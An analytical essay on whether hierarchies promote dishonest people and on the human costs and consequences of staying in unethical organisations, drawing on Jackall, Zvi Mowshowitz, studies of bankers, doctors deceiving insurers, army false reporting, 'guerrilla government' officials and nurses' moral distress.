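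Every ambitious manager needs allies. A manager who cares about honest accounts as well as her career is a risky ally because she may one day refuse to cover for a colleague, so colleagues who can choose will choose someone else. The same goes for a manager who cares a great deal about her family or her religion. According to Zvi, managers come to treat devotion to the contest for promotion as a virtue in itself, reward it in others and punish its absence. Anyone who visibly cares about anything else loses, even when her other concerns do the company no harm.

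The argument is ingenious, but it leaves out the managers in comfortable niches. In the example, a manager can stay at the company and stop competing. She gives up any chance of promotion but loses nothing, which is better than losing 5. Some of the ten would do this, until only six were still competing and the contest was worth entering again. Everyone loses only if stopping is about as bad as leaving, for instance because the company dismisses people who no longer seem to be rising. Some ambitious young managers at Alchemy believed this. One said that a manager who accepted an ordinary cost-of-living rise was finished. The older people in the niches were evidence that he was wrong, at least about Alchemy.

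A reader of *Mazes sequence roundup final thoughts and paths forward*, the closing post of the series, complained that the early posts explained these organisations by competition, while the later ones explained them by politics, poor information and a mismatch between personal and company goals. The complaint is fair, and the right remedy depends on the cause. If the problem is competition, a company should make it easier to leave or to stay at the same level. If the problem is that nobody can tell good managers from bad ones, it should focus on finding out what managers actually did.

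Zvi also goes far beyond the evidence when he writes that only managers who let the process consume them entirely can survive. He relied on the book, his own experience and conversations. Some readers who knew large companies well, or whose parents had been managers in them, did not recognise the companies he described.

### What an extra layer does

Raymond Arnold has defended a narrower version, which drops the theory of competition and focuses on the number of layers. In a company made up of a chief executive and someone who makes widgets, the chief executive can see whether the company is making money, and the widget-maker can see whether the widgets work. A manager placed between them learns about both secondhand. With three layers of managers, the people in the middle layer never speak to anyone who deals directly with customers or widgets, so they know only what other managers tell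 them.

The quality of managers' work is hard to see, so their superiors decide whom to promote by looking for signs of it, such as projects that sound impressive. Managers who are good at producing these signs rise and then choose people like themselves. According to Arnold, the process reinforces itself. At first people do valuable work and describe it well. Later they choose the work that will be easiest to describe, and eventually they may produce only the descriptions. By then most of their colleagues are doing the same, and nobody thinks of it as pretending.

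Layers of management can keep bad news from the top even when everyone is honest. If each layer passes on 80% of the bad news it receives, because people are busy or misjudge what matters, a chief executive hears 80% of it with one layer below her and about 41% with four.

Arnold's most useful example comes from his own time at Spotify, where he was building a tool to set up accounts and permissions for new employees. He found that a team in another office was building an overlapping tool. One team could have stopped, or they could have merged the projects, but he noticed how easily he came up with reasons why his own should continue. Both teams carried on for about another year, and neither tool was ever quite finished. No one had lied to management, and Arnold thought of himself as someone who tried hard to reason honestly.

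He wrote this partly as a warning to organisations working on AI safety, where it's very difficult to tell whether a piece of research has helped, so managers would have to rely heavily on appearances. He admitted that his arguments were abstract and suggested that somebody measure how common and how large these problems are. A reply from someone with more than ten years in middle management argued that the extra layers are there to settle disputes between departments. In the reply's example, the workers want a widget blue because blue is easier to make, the marketing staff want it red, and the warehouse wants it smaller. Someone has to decide, and it shouldn't be the chief executive. A company that removed its middle managers to keep itself honest might just pass the same disputes up to its top executives.

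### The arithmetic of four promotions

Arnold and Mowshowitz both rely on selection, where a modest advantage can add up faster than people expect. Suppose that 10% of junior managers are willing to misreport their results, and that misreporting doubles a manager's chance of each promotion.

In a hypothetical company, 10,000 of the 100,000 junior managers will misreport. At each step the company promotes 20% of the misreporters and 10% of the honest managers, which doubles the ratio of misreporters to honest managers. The misreporters' share rises from 10% to 18% after one promotion, 31% after two, 47% after three and 64% after four, when 16 misreporters and 9 honest managers remain.

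In this example, the senior managers are less honest than the junior ones because the company promoted less honest people, not because anyone changed. An outsider who compared the two groups might conclude that power had corrupted the senior managers. She would have to follow individuals through their careers to tell the two explanations apart, so dishonesty among senior managers is not in itself evidence of assimilation.

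The result depends heavily on the size of the advantage:

| Chance of promotion, compared with an honest manager | Misreporters after four promotions | Misreporters after eight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 times | 14% | 19% |
| 1.2 times | 19% | 32% |
| 1.5 times | 36% | 74% |
| 2 times | 64% | 97% |

An advantage of a tenth hardly matters over four promotions. Nobody seems to know the true figure for any real company, and it probably differs between companies. The example also depends on the advantage staying the same at every level. It could shrink, because a manager gains little by exaggerating once all her rivals exaggerate too, or it could grow, if misreporters who reach senior posts prefer to promote people who won't question them.

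The result also depends on the company never catching anyone. If it finds and dismisses 30% of misreporters before each promotion, their advantage falls from 2 to 1.4, and they make up 30% after four promotions. If it catches half of them each time, the advantage disappears, and they stay at 10%. A company therefore doesn't need to catch everyone. But catching half between one promotion and the next would be hard for a company with no record of who did what, and managers who move quickly will often be gone before anyone looks.

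Hiring from outside can help as well. If half the posts at each level go to outsiders, of whom only 10% misreport, the share after four steps is about 22%. (Senior outsiders have usually climbed a similar ladder somewhere else, though, so 10% may be too hopeful.)

Finally, the example treats misreporting as a fixed trait, which it does not seem to have been among the bankers at Wells Fargo. The share of misreporters at the top will be higher than the table shows if honest managers start to misreport after watching others get promoted for it, or if honest managers stop applying.

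### Experiments on bankers and future officials

The ideal test would measure people's honesty when they join an organisation and then track which of them it promotes. The best-known experiments instead test whether a profession makes its members less honest or whether dishonest people are drawn to particular careers.

In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014), Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal studied 128 employees of a large international bank. They randomly assigned some employees to answer questions about their jobs and the rest to answer questions about unrelated matters such as watching television. Each employee then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results. The employees knew in advance which side would win on each toss, and a winning toss could earn them about $20.

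No one could tell whether any individual had lied, but honest reports from a large group should average about 50% wins. The bankers who had answered the unrelated questions reported about 52%, and those who had been thinking about their jobs reported about 58%. If people lied only by reporting losses as wins, the second group misreported about 16% of their losing tosses (8 of every 50). The researchers did not find the same effect when they reminded people in other industries of their jobs.

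When nobody mentioned their work, these bankers were close to honest. The bank had apparently not hired or promoted an unusual number of people who cheat in every setting, though many people took the result as proof that banks are full of dishonest people. Something about thinking of themselves as bankers changed what they did. This supports the "bad barrel" explanation of misconduct over one based on who gets promoted, although the study covered only one bank and small sums in a game.

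In *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (2019), Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo then tried the coin-toss task on other groups of bankers in several countries. They did not find that reminding bankers of their profession generally made them less honest. Cohn and his colleagues replied that banks choose whether to take part in such studies, and the ones that agree may have the least to fear. That is possible, but the bank in their own study had also agreed, which weakens the defence. The safest conclusion is that the first result may be true of some banks but does not describe banking in general.

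Findings from two countries conflict on who chooses a government career. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang had university students in India roll a die 42 times in private and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. Honest totals would average 147. Students who reported suspiciously high totals were more likely to want a government job. The task also seems to predict behaviour outside the laboratory, because government nurses who reported high totals were more likely to be absent from work without a good reason.

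Barfort, Harmon, Hjorth and colleagues, in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019), used a similar dice game with students in Denmark and found the reverse. The more honest students wanted to work for the state, while those who cheated cared more about money and preferred the private sector, which paid better. The researchers concluded that raising public salaries in Denmark would attract more dishonest applicants.

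A natural explanation is that people know roughly what a job offers. Where officials can make money from bribes, a government post attracts people willing to take them. Where they can't, it attracts people who want to do the work and don't mind earning less. If that is right, an organisation's reputation affects whom it can choose from later. In the promotion example, misreporters would make up 80% of people promoted four times if they were 20% of the recruits, and 46% if they were 5%. But both studies asked students what they wanted to do, so they are weaker evidence about who gets the job, and weaker still about who is promoted.

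### How far the findings travel

Together, the experiments give little support to the idea that hierarchies in general favour dishonest people. The case for it still rests mostly on Jackall's interviews, and there are good reasons not to generalise too far from them.

Jackall studied a few American firms in the early 1980s, and their circumstances were unusual. Alchemy had just been through a purge, and a recession followed soon afterwards. Frightened people are likely to talk a lot about loyalty and blame. The managers were almost all men, as Laroche and Jackall record, and many had known one another for years. Other companies refused him access, which might have biased the picture in either direction. Perhaps the worst companies kept him out, or perhaps better-run ones saw no reason to let a sociologist in.

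Jackall believed the pattern was much more widespread. In *Moral Mazes* (1988) he wrote that managers' experiences resembled those of people in universities, medicine, science and politics. Two decades later, he blamed the financial crisis on the same habits among investment bankers and regulators. These are reasonable guesses, but he had not studied those places as closely as Weft and Alchemy. He acknowledged to his interviewer that he had done no extensive fieldwork in decentralised companies, though he suspected from conversations with people who worked in them that personal ties counted for even more there.

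Conditions also vary a good deal within large companies. Sales and plant managers, whose results were easy to measure, were much more inclined than other managers to believe that hard work led to success. Some groups allowed fierce argument among colleagues of similar rank, and a subordinate could usually correct a superior on a matter of fact if he did it tactfully. Problems arose when a question needed judgement or reached the higher levels. An engineer might therefore work for years in an honest part of a company whose senior managers behaved like Brady's critics. Jackall also accepted that a determined leader could impose real standards, although he thought they typically lasted only while that leader remained.

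It's also unclear whether small firms are any better, because he had none to compare with the large ones. Selection should do less harm in them. If misreporters are twice as likely to be promoted, one promotion between the bottom and the top raises their share from 10% to only 18%. An owner who works beside her staff can also see what they do. But a small firm with a dishonest owner can go wrong without selection. An employee who objects has to object to the owner directly, and she has no other department to move to and no out-of-the-way job where she can wait.

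## Deceiving the organisation in order to do right

If objecting openly brings punishment or changes nothing, an ethical person who stays in an unethical system can try to do right in secret. Doctors, army officers and public officials have told researchers that they deceive the institutions they answer to, often for somebody else's benefit. But people also deceive for reasons that have little to do with preventing a wrong, so the two-outcome claim doesn't cover some of these cases.

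### What counts as principled deception

Deceiving one's organisation is principled only if the aim is to prevent a wrong. Suppose a manager orders a safety engineer to delete test results that show a fault. She tells him she has deleted them but keeps a copy for the regulator. A less clear case comes from Medical Economics, a magazine for doctors. A caller spent 45 minutes getting a CT scan approved, and settled on "headache" as the reason after the clerk said it would be enough. If that was not the real reason for the scan, the caller gave a false one, but the clerk had suggested it.

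A person may also lie because her organisation wants her to, as Betty Vinson did at WorldCom. It is harder to classify a branch manager who reports that all her staff have taken a course they had no time for. Nobody told her to lie, but head office would not have accepted any other answer.

Some people hide their opinions only to protect themselves, like a manager who thinks his boss's plan is foolish but says nothing at the meeting. An engineer might also keep quiet about her doubts, but do so to keep a post from which she could later block a dangerous product. Her silence looks the same as the manager's, and only her purpose makes it principled deception.

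Breaking a rule openly involves no deception. For example, a nurse might give a patient a drug without authorisation, then record it and tell her supervisor. If she only records it on a form she knows nobody reads, she has technically disclosed it but is not really being open.

It often helps to ask whether the act would still work if the people in charge knew about it. The engineer with the test results would lose her copy if her manager found out. The nurse's supervisor already knows what she is doing, and Vinson's superiors knew what he was doing.

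### Doctors and insurers

American health insurers review the care that doctors order and refuse to pay for some of it. Wynia (2000), in *Physician manipulation of reimbursement rules for patients*, set out to discover how often doctors deceive insurers to get round these reviews. (An insurer is not usually the doctor's employer. But it decides which care it will pay for, so a doctor who thinks its rules are wrong is in a similar position to an employee who thinks her company's rules are wrong.)

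In 1998, Wynia and his colleagues surveyed a random national sample of 1,124 practising doctors by post about three tactics for getting insurers to cover care that the doctors thought their patients needed. Of the 720 who replied, 39% had used at least one of the tactics "sometimes" or more often in the past year. According to Relias Media's *Study: MDs misrepresent symptoms for payment*, 28% had exaggerated how ill a patient was to help avoid an early discharge from hospital, 24% had changed the official diagnosis, and 10% had recorded signs or symptoms that the patient did not have. These figures add up to more than 39%, so some doctors must have used more than one tactic.

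The researchers compared the doctors who used these tactics with those who rarely or never did:

| Characteristic of the doctor | Odds ratio for using the tactics | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Believes that "gaming the system" is necessary for good care | 3.67 | 2.54 to 5.29 |
| Has had patients ask her to deceive insurers | 2.44 | 1.72 to 3.45 |
| Feels pressed for time during visits | 1.69 | 1.21 to 2.37 |
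| Has more than a quarter of her patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) | 1.60 | 1.08 to 2.38 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that doctors with the characteristic were more likely to use the tactics. For example, if 30% of the doctors who did not think gaming necessary used the tactics, their odds were 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 3.67 gives odds of 1.57, which would mean that 61% of the doctors who thought gaming necessary used them. About 29% of all the doctors thought it necessary, so these percentages would fit the overall figure of 39%. The practice may partly cause the belief, though, since a doctor who already deceives insurers has a reason to think she must.

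According to California Healthline's *PHYSICIANS: One-Third Lie to Insurers to Help Patients*, 37% of the doctors said patients asked them to deceive insurers "sometimes" or more often. Wynia told American Medical News (2005) that the public was "unperturbed" by his findings and that many people were glad to have someone on their side.

Doctors who worried more about prosecution for fraud were no less likely to use the tactics. Dynamic Chiropractic (2000) quotes the researchers' conclusion that enforcing the fraud laws would not solve the problem. This conclusion may be premature, because doctors who deceive insurers also have more reason to fear prosecution, which could hide a deterrent effect.

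In a passage that the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) quotes, the researchers thought that some doctors might see the tactics as a covert way to stand up for their patients, and even as a professional duty. Many probably did deceive in order to help, but the survey can't confirm it. The researchers asked only about care that the doctor considered necessary, and a doctor who profits from a treatment may find it easy to believe the treatment is necessary.

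There is also good evidence that the system encouraged the lying. *Impact of Managed Care on Physicians' Decisions to Manipulate Reimbursement Rules*, a second analysis of the same 720 replies, found that doctors' ethical beliefs had a direct effect, as did patients' requests, lack of time and the share of patients on Medicaid. The burden of dealing with insurers' reviews had an indirect effect. The paper concluded that doctors were responding to these pressures and not simply expressing their own values. The survey fits both explanations, because a doctor can lie for a patient's sake in a system that regularly gives her a reason to lie.

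Yet 61% of the doctors used the tactics rarely or never. Knowing what they did instead would help assess the two-outcome claim. Some may have appealed to the insurer openly, some may have let patients go without the care, and some may have had little trouble with insurers.

The 39% is also uncertain because more than a third of the sample did not respond. If none of the doctors who did not reply used the tactics, the true share was 25%, and if all of them did, it was 61%. Some who replied may also have been unwilling to admit to insurance fraud.

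A later survey by Medical Economics found that 32% of internists (specialists in adult medicine) admitted to fudging diagnoses, while only 10% of paediatricians said they had misled insurers. Wynia suggested that internists treat many patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older people, and so face its picky rules. This again points to the rules as a cause. They seem a more likely reason for so large a gap than paediatrics attracting more honest people.

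### Officers who certify the impossible

A doctor may be able to avoid lying by arguing with an insurer, but some US Army officers had to certify training that nobody could have completed. A 2002 Army War College study counted 297 days of required training for company commanders, who had only 256 days available. If none of the training could be combined, a commander could complete at most about 86% of it. In 2012, Army inspectors visited 16 sites and found none where companies could complete all the mandatory tasks in the Army's deployment cycle.

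Units could rarely report this. In *Lying to Ourselves*, Wong and Gerras (2015) asked what officers did instead. Both were retired officers working at the War College, and they spoke with scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders, as well as some civilians. The officers tended to insist at first that they did not make false reports. After about twenty minutes, they usually started to mention "fudging" or "checking the box", and after admitting this they talked more freely.

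One captain said a squad of nine would pick its smartest soldier to take an online course nine times, so that everyone had a certificate. Another captain's unit had to report its quarterly training on preventing sexual assault, so it gathered the platoons around the radio and told them not to touch girls. Army rules also require officers to hold regular counselling sessions with the people they evaluate, but most of these sessions never took place. Officers made up the dates, taking care to avoid weekends.

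The officers did not generally think of this as lying. Wong and Gerras attribute this to "ethical fading", researchers' term for the way people stop seeing a decision as a moral one. An officer may feel uneasy the first time he signs for a session that never happened. After dozens of such forms, he signs just to get the paperwork through. Ticking a box is also easier than telling a superior something false in person, especially when the report seems to have no consequences. One officer had made hundreds of illustrated reports on incidents in a war zone and had no idea where any of them went.

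Many officers also felt that a pointless question didn't deserve an accurate answer. They said they were careful with reports that commanders needed for a real decision, such as a call to evacuate the wounded. But they disagreed about which reports were trivial. Some thought an accidental weapon discharge could go unreported, while others considered it a serious breach of discipline that they had to report.

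A few cases come close to principled deception. In one, a roadside bomb injured a platoon leader and the officer who was about to replace him, and the Army required both to be assessed for brain injury. A captain falsified the report by changing how far one of them had been from the explosion, so that nobody would order an evacuation. He believed that his soldiers would die if they had no leader during the handover, although an officer with an undiagnosed brain injury could also have put them in danger.

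The invented counselling dates are different, because those officers were not preventing any wrong and their superiors expected them to make up the dates. Staff at the Pentagon knew that much of the data they received was wrong, and one of them said he used to send in false data himself. Wong and Gerras call this "mutually agreed deception". This is much closer to a system that has made falsehood routine than to an ethical person resisting one. Some officers also lied for their own sake. A commander who truthfully reported 85% while everybody else reported 100% would look like a failure, at a time when the Army was shrinking.

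The discussions show how the practice works, but not how many officers do it. If the researchers pressed people until they admitted something, the practice may look more common than it is. A questionnaire, however, might have recorded only the denials from the first twenty minutes. Wynia's survey may also have missed cases, since a doctor who no longer thinks of a changed diagnosis as a deception may not report it.

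### Officials who resist in secret

The clearest examples of principled deception come from government. O'Leary (2020), in *The ethics of dissent managing guerrilla government*, uses "guerrillas" for public servants who secretly work against the wishes of their superiors. During Ronald Reagan's presidency, staff in the Seattle office of the Environmental Protection Agency planned a common strategy without telling the political appointees who ran the office, and did not carry out orders they disagreed with. In Nevada, four government scientists secretly worked for a law to supply water to the state's wetlands. Congress passed it, although the scientists' superiors had testified against it.

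Unlike the officers who made up dates, these people knew that they were resisting and expected their superiors to stop them if the resistance was discovered. But O'Leary's cases also include officials who wanted revenge or who were confident but wrong. An official who delays a permit out of spite uses the same methods as one who delays a harmful order. Even the sincere ones were replacing their superiors' view of the public interest with their own, and whether they had any right to is a separate question. Not all of her cases were secret. Claude Ferguson, a US Forest Service ranger, joined a lawsuit against his own agency over off-road vehicles in a national forest, which is closer to open objection.

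According to O'Leary, officials are more likely to resist in secret when they have few ways of objecting inside the agency, when objecting openly seems to have worse consequences than resisting secretly, and when they think leaving would make the policy worse. These conditions are close to premises 3 and 4 of the two-outcome claim, that open action fails and that the person stays. In the University of Kansas's *How public organizations can manage dissent to avoid possible leaks, 'guerrilla government'* (2017), she says that the more an organisation suppresses professionals, the more likely they are to defy it.

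She had some experience of this herself. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, she served on a group that reviewed NASA's return to flight. Its two leaders at first refused to publish findings that reflected badly on NASA. She and other members planned to have the group's contractors leak a minority report, because the contractors were leaving within a week. The leaders then changed their minds, and the members, who had preferred to publish openly, dropped the plan.

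O'Leary chose cases in which officials had resisted, so they can't tell us how often people in that position choose secrecy. A survey of federal officials in Brazil gives a rough idea. In 2017, Schuster, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2021), in *Exit, Voice, and Sabotage*, asked them to imagine that management insisted on a policy which they were convinced was against the public interest and could cause significant harm. The president at the time, Michel Temer, was deeply unpopular and faced accusations of bribery. About 1,700 officials answered the questions on resistance. These are the shares who said they would react in a given way "often" or "almost always":

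| Reaction to the harmful policy | Share of officials |
| --- | --- |
| Try to convince management to stop it | 64% |
| Privately try to convince colleagues not to implement it | 38% |
| Quit | 34% |
| Privately inform outside groups or the media | 30% |
| Privately try to disobey | 25% |
| Privately try to undermine it inside the agency | 24% |

Open objection was much more popular than any kind of secret resistance. Of the officials willing to use at least one secret method, 74% would also object openly, so most saw secrecy as an addition to objecting rather than a substitute for it. Only about 8% would rarely or never do any of these things.

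Another result complicates the two-outcome claim, which is about people who stay. Schuster and colleagues report that 11% of the officials who would often quit were willing to engage in sabotage, compared with 3% of those who preferred to stay. (These low percentages apparently refer to an overall score, not to any single method.) An organisation could therefore lose its secret resisters because they quit, without catching any of them.

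Stated intentions are weak evidence, however, because people risk nothing by promising courage in a survey. Only 15% of the officials who received the questionnaire responded. The researchers also told them to assume they were convinced the policy was harmful, whereas in real life people have to reach that conclusion themselves, often with only part of the facts. Brazilian officials also have strong protection from dismissal. Those who thought they could easily lose their jobs, or whose work was closely supervised, were less willing to resist in secret, but neither factor clearly affected their willingness to object openly.

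Officials can sometimes help people without objecting or deceiving anyone. Zacka (2017), in *When the State Meets the Street*, describes his eight months as a volunteer receptionist at an antipoverty agency in an American city. On his first day, he had to turn away people without appointments because the office had stopped seeing them. When a man with two screaming children shouted at him, he replied that he was just doing his job. That afternoon, a case manager whose client had not turned up told him to send in anyone he thought needed to see her. This gave him real power over who got help, and he noticed that he could hide it from the clients by repeating that he was just doing his job.

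This was discretion, not principled deception. The case manager had offered him that discretion, and the only people he could mislead were the clients. If he had let people in against the director's orders and recorded them as having appointments, he would have been deceiving the agency. Discretion lets an ethical person avoid both of the claim's outcomes, because the rules leave her enough room to do the right thing.

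She may use that discretion badly, though. *When the State Meets the Street*, Ehrett's review of Zacka's book of the same name, lists three ways Zacka thinks such workers go wrong. Some become indifferent to their clients, some get too involved in individual cases, and some worry so much about abuse of the system that they refuse people benefits they are entitled to. All of them may end up sorting clients into the deserving and the undeserving by their own rules, and an agency that can't see how its staff decide will find this hard to correct.

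### How a false report keeps a bad rule in place

When people deceive an organisation to get round a bad rule, they usually also hide that the rule is bad. Suppose army headquarters adds ten days of required training each year if units report completing everything, and removes ten days if they report less than 90%. Units have 256 days available for training, and the requirement starts at 297. If every unit honestly reports 86%, headquarters cuts the requirement to 287 days. Units can then complete 89%, so headquarters cuts it again to 277, of which they can complete 92%. But if every unit reports 100%, the requirement reaches 337 days after four years. Units can then complete only 76% of it, so each commander has to hide a larger shortfall than he did at the start.

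A single honest commander can't fix this. If nineteen units report 100% and one reports 86%, headquarters will probably conclude that the twentieth has a poor commander. If ten of the twenty report 86%, headquarters has a reason to question the requirement itself. Each commander is therefore safer lying as long as he expects the others to lie, even if they all want the requirement dropped. One officer told Wong and Gerras that he and his colleagues were "all kind of vultures", ready to turn on the one who told the truth.

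Doctors who deceive insurers can cause a similar problem. Suppose an insurer's rule wrongly refuses a scan to 1,000 patients a year, and doctors change the diagnosis for 400 of them. The insurer then has records of 400 scans that appear justified under its rule, and at most 600 complaints, so the rule looks better than it is. The patients who go without the scan are those whose doctors told the truth. The doctors who lied can see the good they did, but they will probably never meet the patients the rule continues to harm.

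The insurer may also suspect that doctors are lying and demand more proof. Providing it would take doctors more time, and Wynia found that doctors who felt short of time were more likely to deceive. He and his colleagues expected further restrictions to lead to more deception. Of the doctors who used the tactics, 54% said they did so more often than five years earlier, although such memories are not very reliable.

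Pentagon staff knew that the Army's figures were wrong, but not which ones or by how much, so they couldn't use the reports to decide which requirements to drop. The false reports also let senior leaders avoid telling a training course's supporters that their cause was not a priority, which they would have had to do to drop the course. They could put this off for as long as every unit claimed to have completed it. War College researchers had already found in 1970 that inaccurate reporting was rampant, so general knowledge of the problem had not been enough to end it.

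People who are used to false reports may also make them about important matters. American officers abroad had to rate how ready their partner forces were to fight. One colonel said the ratings went down when a new American unit arrived and up when it was about to leave. Read alone, each unit's reports would have shown its partners improving during its tour, whether or not they had.

An official who leaks a document, by contrast, hides her own part in it but reveals the wrong to people who may be able to stop it. The Nevada scientists deceived their superiors, and the law changed. The Seattle staff who did not carry out orders may have prevented some harm, but the orders stayed in place for a more obedient successor to follow. A person who wants to end a bad rule should therefore choose a method that exposes it, if she has the choice. Someone who only wants to protect the patient or soldier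 in front of her may do better to hide what she is doing.

Organisations can also make such lies less necessary. Wong and Gerras recommend cutting the number of requirements, checking minor ones by sampling instead of asking for an officer's signature, and accepting it when a unit reports 85%. *Doctors Say They Deceive Insurers to Help Patients*, a press report on Wynia's study, quotes similar advice from the researchers that health plans review their own rules where these tactics are common. Both proposals depend on somebody admitting to the deception first. O'Leary surveyed 216 current and former managers, and 213 said that dissent is essential to a healthy organisation if managers handle it well. But the managers Jackall interviewed thought that Brady had behaved badly by reporting the truth about his company's accounts, so an employee would be wise to find out how her manager treated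 the last person who dissented.

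## Being worn down, by exhaustion or by losing one's standards

An employee who can't stop a wrong openly and doesn't resist it in secret has to keep working beside it or taking part in it. According to the two-outcome claim, this wears her down. She may become exhausted while still thinking the conduct is wrong, or she may stop thinking it is wrong. Researchers have studied the first outcome, exhaustion, mostly in hospitals, and the second, assimilation, mostly through business scandals and laboratory experiments.

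### Moral distress

In a 1984 book on nursing ethics, the philosopher Andrew Jameton described nurses who knew what they ought to do but worked in institutions that made it nearly impossible. He called this moral distress. He distinguished it from moral uncertainty, in which a nurse doesn't know what is right, and from a moral dilemma, in which her principles conflict. *Moral Injury Beyond Burnout*, a review of research on distressed clinicians, gives the example of an intensive-care nurse who keeps treating a patient she believes is past helping. She does every task correctly, but each one adds to her sense of taking part in a plan she disagrees with.

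Jameton's nurse fits premises 2 and 3 of the two-outcome claim, because she has standards and can't act on them. But premise 1 may be false of her hospital, which might have too few beds because of a pandemic, or continue a treatment because the patient's family insists. Research on nurses can therefore show what happens to people who can't act on their standards, but distress among nurses doesn't mean their hospital is an unethical system.

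The questionnaires mix these causes. For *The relationship between moral distress, burnout, and considering leaving a hospital job* (2023), Maunder, Heeney and colleagues asked staff at a Toronto hospital to rate 27 situations from 0 to 4, once for how often each happened and once for how much it distressed them, then multiplied the two ratings. Someone who frequently had more patients than she could safely care for, and found this very distressing, scored 16 for that item. Care that suffered from a lack of resources, equipment or beds averaged 4.2, one of the highest averages, and fear of retribution for speaking up averaged 3.2. Only the second of these resembles Betty Vinson's position at WorldCom.

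### A residue that builds up

Jameton's definition covers a single episode. In 2009, Elizabeth Epstein and Ann Hamric proposed that repeated episodes produce a "crescendo effect". Distress rises during an episode and then falls, but not all the way back. The remaining distress, known as "moral residue", raises the level from which the next episode starts.

Suppose each episode adds 10 units of distress, 8 of which soon fade and 2 of which remain as residue. If the residue never fades, a nurse's first episode takes her from 0 to 10 and leaves her at 2, and her tenth starts at 18 and peaks at 28. If half of the accumulated residue fades before each new episode, she never starts one above 2 or peaks above 12. Distress therefore builds to a crescendo only if the residue fades slowly relative to how often episodes occur, which is more plausible for a nurse who faces the same problem every week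 than for one who faces it once a year.

*Adverse Moral Selection* (Nikolic, 2026) summarises Epstein and Hamric's view that the build-up of distress tends to end in one of three ways. The nurse may become numb, burn out and leave, or object more and more strongly. If she objects, the distress has led her to speak out instead of wearing her down, and the strong reading of the two-outcome claim does not allow for that.

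### Moral injury

The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, who treated American veterans of the Vietnam War, introduced the term "moral injury" in the 1990s. He used it for the harm soldiers suffer when someone with legitimate authority betrays what is right in a high-stakes situation. In 2009, Brett Litz and colleagues widened the definition to include lasting harm from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's deepest moral beliefs. The doctors Simon Talbot and Wendy Dean applied the idea to American medicine in 2018. They argued that many doctors who seemed burnt out were suffering moral injury because the health system kept them from doing right by their patients.

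Vinson could have suffered moral injury under either definition. Scott Sullivan, her finance chief, had assured her that she had done nothing illegal, which she could reasonably have seen as a betrayal by someone in authority. She had also made the entries herself, which the wider definition covers.

There is some evidence that taking part does more lasting harm than watching. Gherman, Arhiri and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ moral suffering, burnout and turnover intentions*, studied 463 Romanian nurses in 2022 and reached 350 of them again in 2024. In the first survey, they randomly assigned nurses to answer questions about something wrong that they themselves had done during the pandemic, or about something wrong that they had only witnessed. The questions measured how far the memory involved frustrated psychological needs. For nurses who recalled their own conduct, greater frustration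 still predicted burnout and thoughts of leaving two years later. For those who recalled someone else's conduct, it no longer did. (The second group's result might have failed to reach statistical significance by chance, so this is weaker than direct evidence of a difference between the groups.)

Moral injury now has a modest place in psychiatry. Harvard University's *DSM recognizes moral injury, thanks to Human Flourishing Program research* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the American Psychiatric Association widened a category in its diagnostic manual from "Religious or Spiritual Problem" to "Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem". Harvard's Human Flourishing Program had pressed for the change. According to Psychiatric Times' *Moral injuries make the DSM-5 and nurses get a shout out*, the category is one of the manual's "other conditions" that may need clinical attention. The manual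 does not count these conditions as mental disorders, so the change allows clinicians to record and treat a moral problem without diagnosing a mental disorder.

### Whether distressed staff leave

The two-outcome claim is about people who stay, so it matters how many of the people in distress go. Maunder and colleagues surveyed the Toronto staff six times over fifteen months. They measured moral distress in the spring of 2021 and asked about leaving in early 2022. These are the answers from staff who worked with patients:

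| Moral distress in spring 2021 | Considering leaving the job, but not health care | Considering leaving health care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | 5% | 0% |
| Medium | 15% | 20% |
| High | 21% | 17% |

Staff with medium distress were much more likely to think of leaving than staff with minimal distress, but high distress made little further difference. Even in the most distressed group, 62% were not considering leaving. Only 127 people answered the question.

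Thinking about leaving is also different from leaving. Boden, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Work-related Well-Being, Turnover Intention, and Completed Turnover*, surveyed 1,162 nurses at two large hospitals in the north-eastern United States and then checked payroll records for an average of 16 months. Of the nurses who left, 46% had said they planned to, compared with 13% of those who stayed. About 15% of all the nurses had planned to leave, which implies that only about one in five of those planning to leave had done so by the end of the study.

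Most of the nurses who wanted to leave were therefore still at work more than a year later, and some may have been in the position that premise 4 describes. But the study measured burnout, not moral distress. Nurses who felt burnt out at least once a week left at about four times the rate of those who seldom did, with a wide margin of error (1.8 to 8.8 times). The payroll records also didn't distinguish nurses who resigned from those who retired or were dismissed.

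### Why a single survey can't show the cause

Most studies of moral distress question people only once. *Moral Distress and Emotional Exhaustion in Healthcare Professionals* (Orgambídez, Borrego and colleagues, 2025) combined 14 studies with a total of 2,425 participants, mostly nurses, and only one of those studies followed people over time. Staff with more moral distress were also more exhausted. The correlation was 0.33, which means that differences in one measure account for about 11% of the differences in the other.

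A correlation of 0.33 could appear even if moral distress never exhausted anyone. Suppose a hospital has an understaffed ward and a well-staffed ward, each with 100 nurses. On the understaffed ward, 80 nurses are exhausted from overwork and 80 are distressed about poor care. On the other ward, both figures are 20. Within each ward, distressed nurses are no more likely than the rest to be exhausted, so 64 nurses on the understaffed ward are both distressed and exhausted, as are 4 on the other ward. Across the hospital, 68 of the 100 distressed nurses are exhausted, compared with 32 of the 100 others. The difference in staffing alone produces a correlation of 0.36.

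Exhaustion may also come before moral distress. An exhausted nurse may find every compromise harder to bear and so report more distress about the same events. Maunder and colleagues found some evidence of this. Staff who had become detached from their patients by the autumn of 2020 reported more moral distress the following spring, and distress in the spring predicted burnout the next winter. The researchers suggested that burnout and moral distress reinforce each other.

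Their analysis did not adjust the winter results for how burnt out people had been at the start, so it can't rule out the simpler explanation that some people were burnt out throughout, which would produce both findings. The researchers acknowledged a related problem, that the distress people reported in the spring might have begun long before.

The easiest way to tell workload from moral distress is to ask what would help. A nurse who has too many patients but believes each gets the right treatment needs fewer shifts or more colleagues. The intensive-care nurse who thinks her patient is past helping would face the same problem after a month's holiday, even on a fully staffed ward. Similarly, an accountant like Vinson could work ordinary hours and still lose sleep from moral distress. A staff shortage often causes both, though, because an overworked nurse also gives worse care.

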